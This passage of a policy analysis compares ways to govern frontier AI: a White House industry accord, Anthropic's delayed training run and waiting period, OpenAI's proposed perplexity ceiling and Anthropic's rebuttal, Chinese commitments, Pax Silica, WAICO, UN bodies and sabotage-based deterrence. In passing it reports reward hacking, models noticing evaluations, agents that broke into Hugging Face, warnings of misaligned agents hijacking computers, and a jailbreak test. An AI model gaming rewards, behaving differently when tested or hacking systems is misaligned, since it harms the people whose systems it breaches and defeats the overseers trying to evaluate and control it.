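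Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on 29 September. The accord commits developers to internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The companies also agreed to meet and develop common standards.

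Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." It sets no limit on training, compute or speed. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting without signing, so the accord does not cover two of the largest cloud providers or Nvidia's main American competitor. It could still lead to a domestic system for checking companies, since its text acknowledges that governments might later turn the steps into law.

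### A delayed training run

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from fully automating its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that companies would have to assess risks before they train a model, use it internally or sell it. A regulator could ban the release of a model that was too dangerous.

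Amodei also announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no incident had caused the delay. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving models to security, monitoring and similar work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Smaller-scale research continued, and Anthropic said it would extend the delay if its security was not good enough by January.

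A critical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check either date. The company had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October. The blogger thinks there was some real delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but Anthropic alone decides when the work is finished.

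The delay is also weak evidence of how fast Anthropic is advancing overall. 凤凰网 reports that the company had three unreleased internal models, dated August, September and November, and that the November one scored well above Fable 5.2, its best released model. A company can postpone one large training run and still make rapid progress through post-training and research, so two governments checking each other would need to see all of that work.

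Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 48 days later. At that pace, a 60-day wait would often keep a model out of capabilities research until a newer one had come out.

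Gan's simulations suggest that a rule like Amodei's waiting period increases worldwide risk if only the leading country follows it, so the waiting period would be safer if Chinese labs observed it too. The two governments could reasonably discuss it early in their talks, though they would need people inside the labs to check compliance.

Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Joint leadership would address the first reason, since China would stop too, but not the other two. thezvi wants him to say plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Anthropic's support for pacing is therefore not evidence that it would accept the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Plan A, which allows slow progress under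 shared limits, seems closer to what Amodei wants.

### Measuring a limit by perplexity

Any shared ceiling would need a way to tell when a model has reached it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November, Pachocki recommends using perplexity for this, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Researchers test it on text it has not seen before. If the test has N tokens and the model gave the correct one at position i a probability of pᵢ, its loss is

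L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Perplexity is e^L, so the two measures always rank models in the same order. A lower loss means better predictions, and e^(−L) is the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token. Pachocki reports OpenAI's losses on its main test set. The percentages below assume that he used natural logarithms, as researchers normally do:

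| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A model used on open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results |
| Models still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Small improvements in prediction have come with large changes in ability, and nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss (the measure of prediction error). Pachocki wants developers to agree on a loss that none of them will go below until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to today's main monitoring method, which relies on reading the reasoning that a model writes out. He thinks AI could produce many advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, too quickly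 for safety research to keep up.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, supported the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. These limits are similar in kind to Plan A's ceiling, but companies would set them. Altman and Brockman write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control. In September, OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models without knowing whether its rivals were doing anything similar, and they say the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

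The proposal lacks most of what a binding limit needs. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that OpenAI has not explained how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do.

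### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own losses and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit, mainly because it measures only pre-training. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, and this can add a great deal of ability without changing the loss.

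IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, and o3 had 0.902. On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan also expects companies to game the measure. Under a ceiling, a company could easily do this by making its model look worse at predicting text, for example by testing it on unfamiliar material. A limit on pre-training alone would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's recent tests, models with more pre-training behaved somewhat better. The automated misalignment score fell from 3.19 for the small Haiku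 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, though Kaplan warns that the models' growing awareness of being tested complicates the comparison.

Pachocki had already conceded that loss misses advances outside pre-training and that labs would struggle to compare their figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi's account of the reactions, reports a METR employee's view that loss is still a much better measure than compute, because a large part of recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently. Both points seem right. Loss would reflect algorithmic improvements that a training-compute threshold misses, but it would have missed most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and late 2025.

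Kaplan would combine several measures: tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, embedded auditors, and a waiting period before a lab uses a new model to build the next. That is more accurate, but harder to verify and harder to turn into one number that two governments could write into a treaty. Inspectors can estimate FLOP from chips and electricity, but they can measure a rival's loss or test scores only by running its unreleased models. OpenAI measured its published losses on its own internal code, which it would be very unlikely to give Beijing as a test set. Rough compute limits that inspectors can check, with joint capability tests for the largest models, might work better than either company's proposal alone.

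### What Chinese developers have promised

Chinese developers have also made safety promises, but none amounts to a limit on progress. Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, was one of 16 companies from around the world that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories agreed to define thresholds of intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of commitments on testing and security.

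The Seoul promise comes closest to a common commitment by American and Chinese developers, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also signed it. But each company sets its own thresholds, so a signatory can keep the promise without ever slowing down. The White House accord and the newer pacing proposals are American. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to shut China out of global AI governance, so a Chinese company would take a political risk by endorsing it. Chinese developers are more likely to accept a limit after Beijing has agreed to one.

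### Whether companies could keep such promises

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A deal among the leading labs not to build better models before a certain date would be an obvious target, even if they made it for good reasons. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as wanting companies to set standards voluntarily in the meantime, because laws take time. Common testing standards are much safer legally than an agreed limit on the pace of development. Kaplan describes OpenAI's idea as one that labs could adopt individually, which may reduce the legal risk but also leaves each lab free to change its mind. An agreement between states would largely remove the antitrust problem,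 because the companies would be obeying a law rather than making a deal with each other.

A limit could also protect the companies that already lead. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics have warned of government intervention that mainly protects incumbents and their profits. The draft by Scher and colleagues is open to this criticism, because companies could keep selling models that no newcomer would be allowed to match. But many capable models already exist, some with open weights, so companies would still compete on price. Under Plan A, companies would have to publish their methods, which would help newcomers. If the leading labs wanted protection, they should prefer a halt, but none has asked for one. Amodei also opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further and wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules, positions that would cost Anthropic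 money.

In 2025 Brockman backed Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict state regulation of AI. His support is consistent with preferring one shared standard to fifty state laws, but legislators have an easy reason to wait when a company asks for limits while its president funds opponents of those limits.

Promises by American labs cannot close the gap left by open weights. Evaluators, waiting periods and delayed releases all depend on a company keeping control of its model, and a developer permanently gives up that control by publishing the weights. Willison describes a July open letter defending open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign it, although the company says it has never called for a ban on such models. Under a shared ceiling, the two governments would have to agree on when a company may publish weights, and any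 restriction would fall mostly on Chinese developers.

The companies also have much more money at stake than they did a year ago. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, and it warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors and cost it revenue. Tech Trenches reports that the shares rose about 7% on the morning the training delay made headlines. Investors clearly did not see six weeks as a serious cost, but the rise is poor evidence that they welcomed the delay, because index funds had to buy the shares that day. A halt lasting years would be a different matter, and the companies have offered nothing close to that. Their proposals would be more useful to Washington as a basis for domestic rules on evaluators, incident reports and waiting periods, which it could then offer to match with Beijing's.

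## Other ways to lead: an allied bloc, the United Nations, or deterrence

Washington does not have to make Beijing a partner in order to shape how AI develops. It could lead a bloc of allies that gets well ahead of China and negotiates from there. Governments could also write rules through the United Nations or another body that any country can join. Or the two powers could do without an agreement, and each could threaten to sabotage any project of the other's that went too far. These options compare with joint leadership as follows:

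| | Who sets the rules | Why others would obey | What happens to the country left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Joint leadership** | The United States and China | Access to chips and AI, and fear of sanctions | A holdout loses its chip supply and may face force |
| **Allied bloc** | Mostly Washington | Need for American chips, models and protection | China loses access to chips and gets an offer later |
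| **Universal bodies** | All the members | Consent and shared benefits | Any country can join, but none can compel the two powers |
| **Threatened sabotage** | Nobody, since each power decides what it will tolerate | Fear of losing a project | Countries too weak to carry out sabotage have no say |

### An allied lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the fullest case for an allied lead by comparing two futures. In the future Anthropic wants, Washington stops Chinese labs from smuggling or renting American chips and from distilling American models. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing. In the other, the loopholes stay open and Chinese models remain a few months behind. Beijing uses them for repression and hacking, and Chinese companies win much of the world market by charging less.

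Anthropic expects other countries to follow American rules because they will want the best models, and it thinks each new partner would make the bloc more attractive to the next. The company supports AI safety talks with Chinese experts, but thinks they will go best while the United States has a large advantage. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the plan because it sells the models that the bloc would export.

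The plan depends on compute. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Critics of export controls say scarcity will push Chinese labs to find better algorithms. Anthropic replies that finding them takes compute too, because a lab with more chips can run more experiments. That is probably true of ideas that only work at large scale. But an analysis that Scher cites found that many useful ideas take only a handful of chips to develop, so chip controls would slow Chinese research less than they slow Chinese training.

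Anthropic also argues that a close race is bad for safety, because companies rush their releases and governments hesitate to regulate. It says only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are good evidence that Chinese safeguards against misuse are weaker, but they reveal little about which country is more likely to lose control of a very capable system. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were American.

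A longer lead over China also would not stop American companies from racing one another, the problem OpenAI complained of after its pause in September. An allied bloc would therefore need to limit its own companies too, which is why Amodei's September essay paired the lead with common standards for companies in democracies.

According to The Indian Express, Amodei suggested in that essay that widening the American lead over the next three to five years would give both countries more room to negotiate limits. He would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A mutual "speed limit" on AI that improves itself might come later. He thinks a full global pause is unlikely because it would be so hard to verify.

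Amodei also warned that within six to twelve months, sufficiently capable misaligned agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If he is right, limits that arrive in three to five years will be very late. The narrow agreements do not need to wait for a longer lead, and the two governments already plan to discuss testing. But Amodei would postpone the limit on speed, and if Kokotajlo's estimate is right, AI could have automated its own research by the time it arrives.

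Anthropic also expects a continuing contest for advantage rather than a race with a finish line. That seems right, but it makes Qian's question of how far ahead would be enough even harder to answer.

### Whether a longer lead would make a deal easier

Gan's game can test Anthropic's claim that a large lead helps negotiations. Suppose China expects a share *s* of the control in a race, and that an agreement would preserve the American lead by giving China the same share. With the payoffs used earlier, the agreement is worth 0.7 + 3.6*s* to China before monitoring costs, a race is worth 2.4*s* − 0.2, and a successful secret advance is worth 3.2. Monitoring has to be strong enough to deter China from cheating and cheap enough that China still prefers the agreement to a race. Both are possible only if the response window *w*, in months, satisfies

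w ≥ 27 × ln[(3.4 − 2.4s)/(0.9 + 1.2s)] / (0.9 + 1.2s)

With a 12-month window, *s* must be at least 38%. If China could no longer copy American models, a two-year lead would give a window of about 24 months, and *s* could be as low as 18%. Anthropic therefore has a point, since even a very unequal agreement is enforceable when a cheat would need two years to catch up.

The bloc would have difficulty avoiding a crisis in the years before it could offer its terms. Racing is worth 1.0 to China if it expects half the control, but only about 0.2 if it expects 18%, and the unequal agreement would be worth hardly more than that after subtracting the burden of monitoring. Chinese leaders who foresaw this would have strong reasons to stop the bloc's lead from growing, whether by cutting off rare earths, spending more on chips or sabotaging American projects.

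That period could be dangerous for military reasons too. Rendall and colleagues note that scholars since Thucydides have treated uneven growth and the resulting power shifts as a cause of war. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or build an impenetrable missile defence, so that the enemy could no longer retaliate after a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such efforts. Even if he is right, a government that feared losing its deterrent might be quicker to attack in a crisis. Anthropic writes that an "overwhelming AI advantage" would deter aggression, but Beijing could read that as a threat.

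### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the nearest thing to an allied AI bloc. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors, critical minerals and energy. India was not in the original group, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. By June 2026 the initiative had 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

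On 15 November the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the State Department's text. The signers agree to jointly protect sensitive technology that would give "hostile actors" a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. They also agree to jointly protect the infrastructure behind AI supply chains, such as ports, energy systems and communications networks, and to set up working groups. The State Department has proposed five groups, on subjects that include supply chains, AI adoption and security.

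The declaration sets no limits on frontier AI. Its signers do not promise to cap training, test models or report accidents, and they set no penalties for a member that lets chips leak to China. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that in June nearly three dozen countries signed a separate declaration that favours pro-growth policies over strict regulation. If Washington later asked its partners to accept a restriction, many of them would have to reverse a commitment it had only recently persuaded them to make.

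Pax Silica brings together countries that a restriction would need. Japan and South Korea, both supplier states, signed in November. Taiwan and the Netherlands did not, although *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign the following week. Bean lists the usual criticisms that the grouping is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. A non-binding text can still be useful if its members share customs records and tighten their own export rules, but that depends on working groups that had not produced anything when the ten countries signed.

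China objected at once. Its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and opposed "exclusive groupings", Tseng reports in The Epoch Times. The United States had released its rule on rented chips at about the same time, so China had reason to see the two as one policy.

### Bodies open to every country

China's alternative is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed its founding agreement in July 2026. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more countries signed at the end of that month, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania.

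By November WAICO had 38 founding members. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first to approve the agreement and was still preparing for full operations. The Russian business site Klerk gives 26 November as the date of Russia's acceptance and the date the agreement takes effect, so the organisation may not yet have legal force for the other members.

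WAICO's planned work is mostly about development. According to Klerk, the organization will help members exchange technology, align their national strategies, run joint research and training, and bring AI into industry and medicine. Countries would follow its rules because they wanted that help. None of the work described here would limit how capable a model may become.

Waico's membership would make a limit hard to enforce anyway. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* points out that the first 29 signers included no country from the G7 or the European Union, so the United States, Japan and the Netherlands were all absent. Without those countries, the organisation has little control over the supply of advanced chips. The Business Times still warns against dismissing Waico, because even without formal authority it could influence the way much of the world uses AI.

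UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke at the launch and, in effect, argued against joint leadership. He said that technology that will shape everyone's future cannot be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up two bodies, neither of which can bind a government: an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in which 40 experts assess the evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which governments discuss it. The resolution scheduled the Dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

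*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) goes further and proposes a global system with the UN at its centre. Zeng Yi is at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is at Cambridge. The report's contributors include people from Alibaba, Tencent and MiniMax, but nobody from an American AI developer. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh released it through the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation.

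They mainly argue that AI risks cross borders, so no country's rules can contain them. They note that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Part of that rise must reflect wider use of AI and more news coverage of it. They also criticise countries that seek strategic advantage through export controls and "technological blockades". In their view, these measures have failed to stop AI from spreading, may weaken the countries that impose them, and leave less room for cooperation.

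Anthropic holds almost the opposite view and calls the controls "incredibly successful". Both views are partly right, since Chinese labs are only months behind despite the controls, and heads of Chinese AI companies say a shortage of compute is a main obstacle. The point about cooperation is harder to test, because China has complained about the controls all year but kept talking.

A universal system would have one great advantage over joint leadership, because the countries living under the rules would have helped write them. But the General Assembly can only recommend, and the United States and China can each veto binding measures in the Security Council. The prospect of a Soviet veto there stopped the Baruch Plan, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a draft that the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed on. A binding UN limit on AI would need the same agreement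 between Washington and Beijing as joint leadership, and many more countries would then have to accept it.

Trump's objection to "globalist regulation" applies more strongly to the UN than to almost any other arrangement. The scientific panel may therefore matter more than the Dialogue, because it can be useful without American consent to any rule. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the outcome depends on how bad each government thinks a catastrophe would be. Chinese leaders have little reason to believe American companies about the danger of AI, but they might believe a panel that included Chinese scientists.

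### Deterrence without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, starts from the ability the United States and China already have to sabotage each other's AI projects. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They reason that if one country were about to build superintelligence, its rivals would face either domination or an AI that nobody controlled, and would sabotage the project to prevent this. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

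A government planning sabotage might begin with spying, then use insiders or hackers to quietly corrupt a rival's training run. It could then move to open cyberattacks on a data centre's power supply or cooling and, in the extreme case, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make these steps clear in advance, build large data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of their projects to avoid mistaken attacks. Countries would keep competing below the point that would provoke an attack, and would also work to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states.

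Deterrence doesn't require a treaty, a Senate vote or trust. Each government only has to protect itself, and a country that expects sabotage has less to gain from racing ahead. Deterrence also gives China the same standing as the United States without anyone having to grant it.

However, the nuclear comparison has the same weakness as in Plan A, because a government would have to act on a guess about what its rival was doing. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often unreliable. A foreign intelligence agency would have to decide which of several companies' unreleased models was a bid for dominance.

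Sabotage would also have to do enough damage. Huawei's Horinger site holds about 2% to 3% of the compute available to China. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, destroying the site would cost China roughly a week of growth. Setting a rival back by a year would mean disabling three-quarters of its compute, which would look much like war. Corrupting a single important training run would take less effort and might waste months, but it would only delay the rival, which would be harder to fool a second time.

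Under Gan's payoffs, quiet sabotage also has to work more often than inspections to deter cheating, and it has to do so without inspectors. Suppose a country secretly breaks out of a mutual pause, and its rival finds the project, wrecks it and so restores the pause. The cheat has wasted its effort and gets 1.9, compared with 2.5 for keeping to the pause and 3.2 for cheating successfully. Cheating is therefore unattractive only if the rival succeeds at least 54% of the time. If inspectors catch the cheat and the punishment is a renewed race, which leaves it with 1.0, a 32% chance of being caught is enough.

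The rival would have good reason to carry out the threat, since a restored pause is worth 2.5 to it and a race only 1.0. Even if war were as bad as a catastrophe and worth 0, sabotage would be the better choice as long as the chance of it starting a war was below 60%. That makes the threat believable, but it is also the most alarming thing about the strategy, because a government that thought this way would accept a risk of war that almost anyone else would consider insane.

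Covert attacks could also cause a war by accident. Rendall and colleagues describe how a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already compromised its systems, so both sides would expect to win. Open sabotage has risks too. The recent attacks on Iran ended inspectors' access to the key nuclear sites, and unlike Iran, the United States and China could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

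MIRI objects that deterrence will not work on everyone. It expects some powerful actors to believe so strongly in the rewards of superintelligence that no threat will stop them, or at least that others will fear such actors exist. It would rather make superintelligence impossible for anyone to build. It also doubts that governments could keep dangerous AI from rogue actors while the frontier kept moving, and cites the AI policy researcher Helen Toner on the difficulty. An ability that needs a giant data centre this year will need a much smaller one in a few years. But MIRI's own proposal also relies on sabotage and air strikes as a last resort, and would face some of the same undeterrable people. Compared with deterrence alone, it adds a written rule about what counts as a breach and inspections that let a country prove it is complying.

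### What could come first

Threatened sabotage is the only alternative that could start without any agreement, and it has the best precedent for growing into joint limits. The United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other for years before they set up a hotline or limited their missiles. If the United States and China each feared an attack on their data centres, they would want to know what might provoke one. Telling each other what would is a step toward a shared definition of forbidden work, and showing that a site was harmless would be a step toward inspections. The AI incident channel they agreed on in September could carry the first such messages.

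Governments might equally respond to the threat of sabotage by hiding their chips. The surest defence is to spread them over many small, secret and well-protected sites, which are the hardest for inspectors to check. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang ask for openness for this reason, but a country that expects an attack has a motive to refuse. Deterrence could support an agreement if the two governments exchanged lists of their large data centres before either carried out a serious attack. After an attack, both would probably start to scatter their chips.

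An allied bloc could build many of the systems that joint leadership needs. If the members of Pax Silica learned to track AI chips from the factory to the data centre, they could later extend the same system to China in a deal that trades chips for inspections. The bloc would also make it easier for Washington to promise Beijing that Japan and South Korea would cooperate. But it exists largely to keep technology from China, and each year spent building it on those terms gives Chinese officials more reason to see American safety proposals as a form of containment. Washington could reduce that suspicion by telling Beijing early what it would accept in return for easing the controls. Amodei's plan leaves that bargain for later, and Pax Silica does not mention one.

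The universal bodies are the least able to act first. They would be most useful after Washington and Beijing agree, when other countries must decide whether to accept the result. A UN vote could make the rules look less like a private arrangement between two powers, and the scientific panel could advise on when to tighten or relax them. WAICO might help Beijing recruit countries that distrust Washington, much as Pax Silica might help Washington with its allies. The United States and the Soviet Union divided recruitment similarly when each brought its own partners into the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

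That division of labour works only if the two clubs stay loose, and Washington's draft letter to its partners is already a move in the opposite direction. If countries had to choose, each club would come to depend on different chips, models and technical standards, and a later agreement would have to merge two systems instead of starting with one. Each power would give up very little now by accepting rules that let countries join both clubs, especially states such as India, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates.
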